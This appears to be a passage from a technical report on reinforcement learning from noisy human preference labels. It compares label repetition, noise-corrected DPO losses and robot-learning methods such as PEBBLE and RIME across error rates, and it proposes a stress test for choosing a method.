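The calculation above assumes that new pairs cost nothing. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis studied the general problem in *Get Another Label?* (2008), for data that people sort into categories. They found that when preparing a new item has a cost, even labelling every item several times can have a considerable advantage, and that relabelling only carefully chosen items is generally better still. In *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010) pointed out that online labour had become cheap enough for preparing the items to cost considerably more than labelling them.

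In the example, suppose an answer costs 1 and a new pair costs $c$. For a new pair, a majority of three answers costs $3 + c$ and is worth 0.32, while a single answer costs $1 + c$ and is worth 0.16. Both give the same value per unit spent when $c$ is about 0.97, so repeating the question is better value roughly when a new pair costs more than an answer.

In simulation, $c$ is close to zero because the replay buffer holds more pairs than anyone could judge. It can be much higher when someone has to reset a physical robot's scene after every attempt, or when the project accepts only pairs that are both recent and clearly different.

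Collecting several answers for each pair can also be the better choice when the training method handles errors badly. Taking the majority of three answers reduces a 20% error rate to 10.4%. PEBBLE succeeded on 93% of Button Press attempts with 10,000 comparisons at a 10% error rate. A project whose annotators are wrong 20% of the time could get roughly the same data with 30,000 answers, three for each pair. When each answer went to a new pair instead, PEBBLE succeeded on 26% of attempts with 20,000 answers, only 5 points more than with 10,000. Nobody has run the experiment with 30,000 answers, but repetition looks far better here, even though the formula favours new pairs. RIME has much less room to improve, since it already reached 93% with 20,000 single answers at the 20% error rate.

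Later work on labelling supports the idea of a threshold. *ActiveLab* (2023) presents a method that decides after each batch of 100 labels whether to ask about new items or old ones. On a robot navigation data set, the option to ask again never made results worse, and it helped more when annotators made more errors. The paper describes repetition as apparently vital when the error rate is above 20%. The 20% figure may not carry over to preferences, because the annotators chose one of several categories instead of comparing two options.

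Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, reached the opposite recommendation for annotators above a certain quality: label as many items as possible, once each. Their method can afford this because it estimates how reliable each annotator is without any repetition:

1. Train a model on the labels as they are.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the model's predictions to estimate how often that person is wrong.
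3. Use these estimates to work out how likely each possible label is to be the true one.
4. Retrain the model with those probabilities as weights, and repeat from step 2.

Experiments on image collections, with simulated and real annotators, confirmed that labeling each image once worked best when new images were free and the number of labels was fixed. TriTrust applies a similar idea to comparisons.

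The two recommendations are compatible because they assume different training methods. *Get Another Label?* and ActiveLab improve the labels by collecting more of them, whereas Khetan and colleagues use the model to compensate for having only one label per example. The model has to be good enough to estimate the annotators' reliability, which is doubtful in the first feedback session of a robot that has just begun to learn.

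*Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023), a study of marking objects in images, found that repeated labels justified their cost only when the training method used each annotator's label separately instead of merging them, though a moderate number of repeats did no harm. A project that pays for three answers should therefore store all three, each with its annotator's name.

A project that repeats some questions has to choose which ones. *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014) presents a method that recalculates after every label which item would benefit most from another. In its example, annotators judge from photographs whether people are adults. They agree about most faces but split almost evenly over someone close to 18, so that one photograph could use up many labels. Close comparisons between segments can use up labels in the same way,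 and the right answer to them also matters less. Extra votes are more useful when the segments clearly differ and the reward model gave the teacher's answer a low probability, since another opinion may show whether the teacher or the model was wrong.

A small set of pairs, each labeled many times, can also serve as a reference for checking other annotators. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) builds such a set by majority vote when no trusted answers exist, and its upper bound on the vote's error rate contains the same factor of (1 − 2ε)². If annotators are wrong 30% of the time, 15 votes per pair would bring the error rate down to 5%. A reference set of 100 pairs would then need 1,500 answers. Repeating labels this much is too expensive for training data but may be acceptable for a reference set that is built only once.

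### How language models respond to errors

Training a language model from comparisons uses much the same mathematics but far more data. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early controlled study of how errors affect this training. They used DPO to train a model with 770 million parameters, which is small by current standards, to summarise Reddit posts and to reply helpfully in a dialogue. A larger model served as the true reward. For each prompt they sampled eight responses, formed four pairs, and added errors at rates from 5% to 50%. They measured the win rate, the share of prompts on which the trained model's response beat that of the model it started from.

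When the error rate was below 30%, raising it by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at an error rate of 45%, with a win rate above 50%, but did harm at an error rate of 50%. People often cite the study as showing that ten more points of errors can lower performance by thirty points, but this applies only at the highest error rates. The decline fits the formula. When data is plentiful, losing a third or even two thirds of its value does little damage, but almost none of that value is left as the error rate nears 50%.

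Gao and colleagues compared random errors, errors concentrated on responses of similar quality, and errors from an imprecise reward model. At equal rates, all three did about the same harm. In the robotics experiments by Li and colleagues, however, the kind of error sometimes mattered a great deal.

Whether filtering helped depended on the kind of error. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs with a large difference in true reward, and didn't replace the ones they removed. A threshold of 0.8 on the predicted probability removed more than half the data, but still improved performance consistently when errors fell mostly on close pairs, because the remaining answers were more accurate. It didn't help with random errors, which are just as common among clear pairs. At a threshold of 0.99, so little data remained that performance fell with every kind of error. No real project has this filter's advantage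 of using the same reward model that defined the correct answers.

### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

Several variants of DPO try to get more from the same noisy answers. If $L$ is the ordinary loss, Chowdhury and colleagues replace it with

$$\hat L = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{given answer}) - \varepsilon\, L(\text{opposite answer})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

In the example from the start of the report, the loss is 0.049 for a correct answer and 3.049 for a wrong one. With ε at 30%, the corrected losses are −2.20 and 5.30. Their average over 70% correct and 30% wrong answers is 0.049, the same as with error-free answers. On average, then, the correction removes the distortion that errors cause. But individual losses are now 7.5 apart instead of 3, and this greater scatter is why extra comparisons are still necessary.

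Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method, called rDPO, on writing positive film reviews. They trained GPT-2 Large on 10,000 pairs and reversed 40% of the answers. After 1,000 training steps, the mean reward for ordinary DPO with error-free answers was 0.99. With the reversed answers, it was 0.88 for ordinary DPO, 0.83 for a version with label smoothing, and 0.99 for rDPO. When they trained a separate reward model first, as in robotics, the correction raised the reward from 0.78 to 0.94.

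By the formula, 10,000 answers at a 40% error rate are equivalent to only 400 error-free ones, which was apparently enough for such a simple task. How much the errors matter depends on how many comparisons the task requires. For a Walker agent, 500 comparisons at the same error rate would be equivalent to only 20 error-free ones.

The correction needs an estimate of ε and becomes unstable as ε approaches 50%. At 45%, it divides by 0.1, so any chance imbalance in the answers grows tenfold. It also doesn't limit the effect of a single bad answer. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a stricter test, under which a reversed answer should lose all influence as the model becomes certain the answer is wrong. The paper proves that Dr. DPO, another robust variant, fails this test. The gradient from such an answer doesn't fade under rDPO either.

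Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, drop the assumption that all pairs have the same error rate. Their loss is

$$-\ln\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x(1-p)\big]$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for the given answer and $\varepsilon_x$ is an error rate for that particular pair. With a constant $\varepsilon_x$ of 5%, this is the allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues made in 2017. Xu and colleagues instead estimate $\varepsilon_x$ with a small classifier, from the length of the two responses, how predictable their wording is, and how far apart the model rates them. In the example, a wrong answer with $\varepsilon_x$ at 30% has a gradient of 0.06 instead of 0.95. At 50% the answer has no effect, and above 50% it counts in the opposite direction. For robots, the classifier could use the distance between segments or the size of the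 joint torques.

### When volume stops helping

The Skywork team reported one of the largest tests of quantity against quality in preference data. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a carefully checked seed set hardly improved the reward model. When people and language models curated the additional pairs in two stages, performance rose steadily, and a few hundred thousand well-curated pairs were enough to beat earlier reward models.

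Random errors alone would not easily explain this, because even with 30% of the answers wrong, 12 million pairs should be as informative as about 1.9 million error-free ones. More likely, many of the added pairs added no new information or contained consistent errors, and the formula doesn't cover either case. The result suggests that size and error rate alone are not enough to judge the value of a cheap data set.

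*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies comparisons in which the preferred response is the best of N candidates. When human labels are scarce, it recommends a larger N, so that each comparison takes more effort but provides more information. When a program can easily supply the labels, it recommends a smaller N and more comparisons. The paper puts the extra effort at no more than about $\log_2 N$ pairwise choices, but that is the number of rounds in a knock-out tournament. Finding the best of eight takes three rounds and seven choices, so human labelers would do more work than the paper suggests.

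A middle course between repeating a pair and asking about a new one is to compare the same item with several different opponents. In the scaling-law analysis mentioned earlier, each response's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins, and the scores become reliable as the number of opponents grows, even though individual judgments are noisy. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) compared ways of arranging these comparisons. With a tight budget, the best method combined a Swiss-style tournament, which usually pairs items with similar records, with an estimate of how informative each comparison would be. With an almost unlimited budget, a method that combines two voting rules ranked the items more accurately than random pairing did.

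Either arrangement could work for segments of a robot's behaviour. A segment that lost to four different segments is probably poor even if one of the four answers was wrong, and the comparisons also provide some information about the other four.

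## Choosing a method for a known error rate

Once a project has estimated its error rate, it can look for a method that suits that rate. Published results help only partly, because most papers test their methods with correct answers, and the few that add errors differ on which method works best with them. The two broadest comparisons, by Cheng and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, agree on some tasks and conflict on others, so a project may need to run a small test of its own.

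### How errors change the ranking

In the earlier comparison, MRN, which checks the Q-function against the teacher's answers, beat PEBBLE on Walker, Quadruped and Hammer when every answer was correct but did worse on all three when some were wrong. In the tests with errors, Cheng and colleagues also included SURF, which trains on the reward model's own answers; RUNE, which explores where reward models disagree; and their own method, RIME, which filters out suspect answers. The table shows averages over five error rates of up to 30%.

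| Task (score) | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (return) | 692 | 211 | 584 | 537 | 838 |
| Cheetah (return) | 605 | 341 | 424 | 539 | 602 |
| Quadruped (return) | 209 | 126 | 153 | 140 | 416 |
| Button Press (success) | 50% | 43% | 27% | 43% | 86% |
| Sweep Into (success) | 19% | 16% | 15% | 15% | 52% |
| Hammer (success) | 26% | 11% | 12% | 6% | 42% |

RIME performs best on five of the six tasks and ties with PEBBLE on Cheetah. SURF, RUNE and MRN perform worse than PEBBLE on all six. In the learning curves, some of these three match or beat PEBBLE at low error rates, but they fall behind as errors become more common.

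The evidence that MRN falls behind when some answers are wrong is stronger than the evidence that it leads when all answers are correct. Its three leads with correct answers come from five runs per method and are only 0.5 to 1.2 standard errors. If the averages with errors cover all 50 runs (ten at each error rate), its deficits on the same tasks are three to four standard errors. The standard deviations with errors are large (281 for MRN on Walker), but they include differences between error rates as well as random variation between runs.

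The results for the Equal and Skip teachers cast more doubt on MRN's leads. Neither teacher gives wrong answers, yet PEBBLE scored higher than MRN with both on Quadruped (743 to 667 with Equal, 776 to 653 with Skip) and on Hammer (53% to 44% with Equal, 55% to 52% with Skip). MRN led with all three error-free teachers only on Walker. It is fairly clear that MRN does worse than PEBBLE when some answers are wrong, but it remains unclear whether MRN does better when there are no errors.

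These experiments don't show that wrong answers reversed the advantage of SURF and RUNE over PEBBLE, because Cheng and colleagues didn't test SURF and RUNE with correct answers. Both methods beat PEBBLE in their original papers, but with other budgets and settings. SURF's advantage on Walker was greatest with 50 or 100 comparisons, and Cheng and colleagues gave it 500 or 1,000. Some of its deficit might have appeared even with a perfect teacher.

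### A second group's results at each error rate

Li and colleagues tested PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and RIME with uniform noise and seven kinds of feature-dependent noise. At every error rate, they used 1,000 comparisons on Walker and Cheetah and 4,000 on Quadruped. Averaging their results over all eight kinds of noise gives the following returns, each based on 40 runs.

| Task and error rate | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | RIME |
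|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 10% | 811 | 574 | 847 | 831 |
| Walker, 20% | 577 | 325 | 595 | 670 |
| Walker, 30% | 327 | 132 | 327 | 455 |
| Walker, 40% | 129 | 64 | 152 | 163 |
| Cheetah, 10% | 585 | 384 | 644 | 585 |
| Cheetah, 20% | 569 | 294 | 573 | 515 |
| Cheetah, 30% | 412 | 186 | 427 | 372 |
| Cheetah, 40% | 213 | 104 | 209 | 155 |
| Quadruped, 10% | 264 | 220 | 269 | 472 |
| Quadruped, 20% | 189 | 192 | 190 | 325 |
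| Quadruped, 30% | 141 | 151 | 122 | 201 |
| Quadruped, 40% | 97 | 100 | 82 | 102 |

On Walker, the filter makes little difference at a 10% error rate but adds about 130 points at 30%. On Cheetah, RIME ties with PEBBLE at 10% and falls behind at higher rates. On Quadruped, RIME leads clearly up to 30%, but at 40% all four methods do badly.

RUNE scored well below PEBBLE on all three of these tasks in the earlier experiments, but here the two are almost level at most error rates, and RUNE is ahead on Cheetah at 10%. Poor tuning doesn't seem to explain the earlier scores, because Cheng and colleagues tuned RUNE's decay rate for each task. Whatever caused the difference, there is little reason to rule out RUNE because a teacher makes mistakes.

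SURF does badly on Walker and Cheetah in both groups' tests, so that result is fairly secure. The groups disagree on manipulation tasks. The next table averages Li and colleagues' returns at uniform error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%.

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 1,193 | 1,647 | 1,123 | 3,328 |
| Sweep Into | 394 | 701 | 342 | 2,172 |
| Hammer | 1,508 | 1,576 | 1,313 | 3,021 |

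SURF beat PEBBLE in eight of the nine combinations of task and error rate. The exception was Hammer at a 10% error rate, where PEBBLE led by 2,478 to 2,080. At 30% on the same task, SURF led by 1,016 to 437. One would expect the higher error rate to favor PEBBLE instead, because SURF multiplies the teacher's answers and PEBBLE does not.

The difference between return and success rate could explain part of this disagreement. A robot arm that reaches for the hammer and lifts it earns some return even if it never drives in the screw, so SURF could have a higher return than PEBBLE but a lower success rate. Success rates are more relevant to a project that needs the task finished.

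A project should choose a method by its score at the project's own error rate, not by how little that score falls as errors increase. In the tables, SURF loses 31% of its return on Quadruped as the error rate rises from 10% to 30%, while RIME loses 57%. SURF is more robust by that measure, but RIME has the higher return at both rates.

### Is efficiency the cause?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that "the pursuit of feedback efficiency leads to over-reliance on feedback quality". Their results only partly support this. PEBBLE is also a feedback-efficient method, and it came second to RIME. All five methods explore before the first comparison and relabel old experience, so the experiments can't show whether either technique makes an agent more sensitive to feedback errors.

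RIME is another counterexample, because it needs fewer comparisons than PEBBLE when some of the comparisons are wrong. In five of six tests at error rates of 20% and 30%, RIME used half as many comparisons as PEBBLE and still did better. The exception was Quadruped at 30%.

A method can also save comparisons by learning from the environment. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, address the problem that an answer doesn't reveal which steps of a segment decided it. Their method works as follows:

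1. A second network, called a world model, learns to predict the next state from the states and actions before it.
2. The network's attention weights, which show how much each earlier step contributes to the prediction, serve as an estimate of each step's importance.
3. The program multiplies the segment's predicted reward sum by each step's importance to get a target reward for that step.
4. The reward model trains on the usual cross-entropy loss plus a penalty for missing these targets.

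If the reward model predicts a sum of 1 for a four-step segment and the importance weights are 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the weights are also the target rewards, so the second step gets most of the credit. Verma and Metcalf report success rates of at least 80% on Meta-world tasks with as little as half the feedback competing methods needed. They also found the method more robust to incorrect feedback. If that holds up, an agent can learn from fewer comparisons without becoming more sensitive to incorrect feedback.

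Where a method gets its additional information may matter more than how many comparisons it saves. The world model learns from what happens in the simulator, so a wrong answer from the teacher can't corrupt its predictions of the next state, although it can still distort the reward sum that the program divides among the steps. SURF's extra labels and MRN's extra check both come from the teacher's answers and pass on any mistakes in them. This hypothesis would explain why MRN does badly with errors and why SURF does badly on locomotion, but not why SURF gets good returns on manipulation.

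### Reasons to distrust the comparisons

Like Verma and Metcalf, Cheng and colleagues tested their own method against its competitors. Researchers usually know their own method best and spend the most time on its settings, though this need not make the comparison unfair. RIME's standard settings gave the best or nearly the best results in trials on Walker with 1,000 comparisons and a 30% error rate, a condition also used in the main comparison. PEBBLE kept its original settings. SURF kept the confidence thresholds its developers had chosen with an error-free teacher, and a stricter threshold might have limited the damage from wrong answers.

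Every method also got at least twice as many comparisons at error rates of 20% and above. This increase applied to all methods, but it favours those that can use the extra answers, and the budget experiments showed that PEBBLE gains little from them on some tasks. The next table shows results for the two methods with the number of comparisons held constant, at 2,000 on Quadruped and 20,000 on Hammer.

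| Task and error rate | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruped, 10% | 292 | 484 |
| Quadruped, 20% | 171 | 400 |
| Quadruped, 30% | 125 | 117 |
| Hammer, 10% | 37% | 47% |
| Hammer, 20% | 20% | 41% |
| Hammer, 30% | 16% | 2% |

At a 30% error rate, RIME loses its lead on Quadruped and falls behind on Hammer, though each figure comes from only five runs. A filter apparently needs enough answers to learn the correct pattern before it can recognise exceptions. With twice as many comparisons on Quadruped, RIME pulled ahead again. On these tasks, RIME is therefore better at a 30% error rate only for a project that can collect the larger number of comparisons.

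Li and colleagues had no method of their own to promote, but their results have weaknesses too. They built their tests on RIME's framework and pretrained the reward model as RIME does. If they pretrained it for every method, their PEBBLE agents had a warm start that the original PEBBLE lacks, which would make RIME's advantage look smaller. They also tried several versions of one kind of noise and kept one for each task and error rate. If they kept the version that RIME handled worst, the averages above slightly understate RIME's performance.

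### Comparing PEBBLE with an on-policy method

RIME, SURF, RUNE and MRN all build on PEBBLE. The B-Pref benchmark instead compares PEBBLE with Preference PPO, which discards old experience and so does not need to relabel it. Lee and colleagues tested both on Walker, Quadruped, Button Press and Sweep Into with all six scripted teachers, including the Mistake teacher, which reverses 10% of its answers.

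They ran each combination ten times and reported the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the runs. They calculated a 95% confidence interval by resampling the runs at random many times and recalculating this mean each time.

PEBBLE outperformed Preference PPO in most environments, with the widest margins on manipulation tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers, whose answers are never wrong, and often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. Lee and colleagues show the results for each teacher only in charts, so it is hard to tell exactly how much each method's performance dropped.

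These results suggest that at a 10% error rate the more efficient method usually still scores higher in absolute terms. Even if PEBBLE loses more than Preference PPO when answers are wrong, it starts from a higher score. The benchmark doesn't test whether the order would change at 20% or 30%.

The comparison also doesn't test whether exploring first helps, because both agents did so, for 10,000 steps with PEBBLE and 32,000 with Preference PPO. Both also used disagreement sampling to choose questions. The main remaining differences are the learning algorithm and the relabelled store of old experience. PEBBLE's results are therefore mildly encouraging about relabelling with a 10% error rate, but some or all of its lead may come from SAC learning more from the same amount of practice.

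Lee and colleagues tuned both methods for each environment, which makes the comparison fairer than one between a tuned method and an untuned one. They don't describe tuning them separately for each teacher, so the results may understate how well a method could do with the Mistake teacher under more cautious settings.

### How often does the filter win?

Li and colleagues report that, in their tests with feature-dependent noise, SURF was often the worst method and RUNE tended to be the steadiest. RIME was not the best in 94% of cases on Cheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped.

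If four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first in 75% of cases. RIME's figures of 63% and 56% are better than that, and only its result on Cheetah counts against it.

The paper doesn't explain how it counted the cases, and its tables of final returns give lower figures. Eight kinds of noise and four error rates make 32 cases for each task. At least one other method had a higher average return than RIME in 26 cases on Cheetah (81%), 16 on Walker (50%) and 9 on Quadruped (28%). RIME had the highest average return in 45 of the 96 cases, RUNE in 27, PEBBLE in 16 and SURF in 8.

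RIME did even better on manipulation tasks, which the three percentages don't include. Li and colleagues report results for all four methods under five kinds of noise. RIME had the highest return in 18 of 20 cases on Button Press and 17 of 20 on Sweep Into, but only 10 of 20 on Hammer. On Hammer, it came first in every case with uniform noise but in none where the teacher confused segments with similar states and actions.

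The tables support the other two observations, with some limits. SURF had the lowest return in 28 cases on Walker and 27 on Cheetah, but in only about half of the cases on Quadruped. RUNE's steadiness is clearest on Cheetah. At a 10% error rate, its average returns for the eight kinds of noise ranged from 606 to 673, while PEBBLE's ranged from 435 to 673.

A filter can also fail. At a 40% error rate on Cheetah, RIME's average return was 2 when the errors fell on the pairs with the smallest predicted difference, and almost zero when those pairs also looked alike. PEBBLE's average returns in the same tests were 188 and 280. A project whose teachers make this kind of mistake very often would be better off without RIME's filter.

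### A stress test for a new project

Since rankings vary so much with the task and the kind of error, a project with time to spare should compare a few candidates itself:

1. Run a pilot, check at least 100 of its answers, and estimate the error rate.
2. Fix the total cost. Every candidate gets the same amount of annotators' time and the same amount of practice.
3. Include plain PEBBLE as a baseline, and an agent trained on random answers to show what score is possible without any useful feedback.
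4. Train each candidate on the answers as they are, and again with a further 10%, 20% and 30% of them reversed at random.
5. Repeat every combination with at least five random seeds, and preferably ten.
6. Plot each candidate's score against the total error rate and see where the curves cross.

The total error rate is lower than the sum of its two parts, because some of the reversed answers were wrong to begin with and become right. If the teacher's error rate is ε and the program reverses a share $r$ of the answers, the total is

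$$\varepsilon' = \varepsilon + r - 2\varepsilon r$$

With ε at 10%, reversing a further 10%, 20% and 30% of the answers gives total error rates of 18%, 26% and 34%.

The full test takes a lot of human teachers' time because each agent produces its own behaviour and needs its own answers. Three candidates at four error levels with five seeds make 60 runs. With 500 comparisons each, that is 30,000 answers, or about 33 hours of judging at four seconds per answer. It makes more sense to run the test on a similar task with a known reward, using a scripted teacher that imitates the measured errors, and then check the winner with human teachers in one or two runs.

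A less demanding version needs only the pilot answers. The project team trains several reward models on copies of the same comparisons, with a different share of the answers reversed in each copy, and checks how well each model predicts a separate set of trusted answers. This shows how errors affect the reward model, but not what happens when the agent acts on a faulty reward and its behavior then supplies the next questions.

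Random reversal is also a harsh test for some teachers, because it reverses answers on clear pairs as often as on close ones. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that this produces answers no reward function can explain. A project whose annotators err mainly on near-ties should repeat the test with errors concentrated on close pairs. If the annotators share a bias, random reversal is too lenient, and the scripted teacher should have the same bias.

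Five seeds are enough to detect only large differences. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 150, as they often do on Walker, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of 95. With ten runs it is 67. The project should also count how many runs fail outright, because an interquartile mean can leave out one or two failures in ten, and a project may train its agent only once.

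This example uses invented numbers. A team checks 100 answers and measures an error rate of 10%. It compares three methods: plain PEBBLE, a method that gets more from each comparison, and PEBBLE with a filter. The table shows each method's average return over ten runs.

| Further answers reversed | Total error rate | Plain | More efficient | Filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 760 | 840 | 800 |
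| 10% | 18% | 690 | 720 | 770 |
| 20% | 26% | 590 | 510 | 700 |
| 30% | 34% | 430 | 290 | 520 |

The efficient method loses more than the plain one with each increase in the error rate, but it stays ahead until the rate reaches about 20%, a figure estimated by linear interpolation between the middle rows. If those two were the only options, the efficient method would be the better choice for the team.

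The filtered method overtakes the efficient one at a much lower error rate, about 14%. With 100 checked answers, the estimate of 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be between 4% and 16%. If the estimate is right, the team would lose about 40 points by choosing the filter, which is probably within the variation between runs. At 18% the filter would gain 50 points, and at 26% it would gain 190. I expect most teams would choose the filter here, unless checking more answers showed that the error rate was well below 14%.

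### Which method at which error rate

At error rates of up to about 10%, PEBBLE with a filter is a sensible default. The filter's benefit depends on the task. With 10% uniform noise, both groups found that RIME did much better than plain PEBBLE on Quadruped but hardly any better on Cheetah. RIME also did at least as well as PEBBLE when all the answers were correct, so the filter seems to do little harm at low error rates.

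There is less reason to add RUNE, SURF or MRN at these error rates. RUNE looks the safest of the three, with a modest lead on Cheetah at a 10% error rate and no clear loss elsewhere in the newer tests. SURF may still be worth trying when the answers are very accurate and a project can collect only 50 or 100 of them, though neither group tested it with errors and so few answers.

At error rates between 20% and 30%, the evidence for a filter is strongest if the errors are close to random and comparisons are plentiful. Both groups found large gains on Quadruped, Button Press, Sweep Into and Hammer. They disagree about uniform noise on Walker, and neither found a worthwhile gain on Cheetah. SURF is a poor choice for locomotion at these rates. This is one of the firmer conclusions because two groups reached it separately. MRN also looks like a poor choice, but that rests on one group's experiments.

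If the errors follow a pattern, the kind of pattern matters more than the exact rate. When particular annotators consistently choose the wrong segment, a method that learns how much to trust each annotator is a better fit than one that evaluates each answer separately. In the tests by Hosseini and colleagues, TriTrust outperformed RIME with such annotators, as long as most annotators were reliable. When all annotators confuse the same kinds of segments, no tested method is reliably better than the others, and the stress test is more useful than any published ranking.

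At error rates of 40% and above, switching methods rarely makes training succeed. In the newer tests, average returns on Walker were between 64 and 163, whereas a well-trained agent scores over 900. Button Press is a partial exception. With uniform noise, RIME's return there was 1,238, compared with 237 for PEBBLE, but RIME had scored 3,806 at a 10% error rate. The sounder plan is to stop and improve the answers by clarifying the instructions, letting annotators decline close pairs or replacing the teacher, then measure the error rate again before choosing a method.
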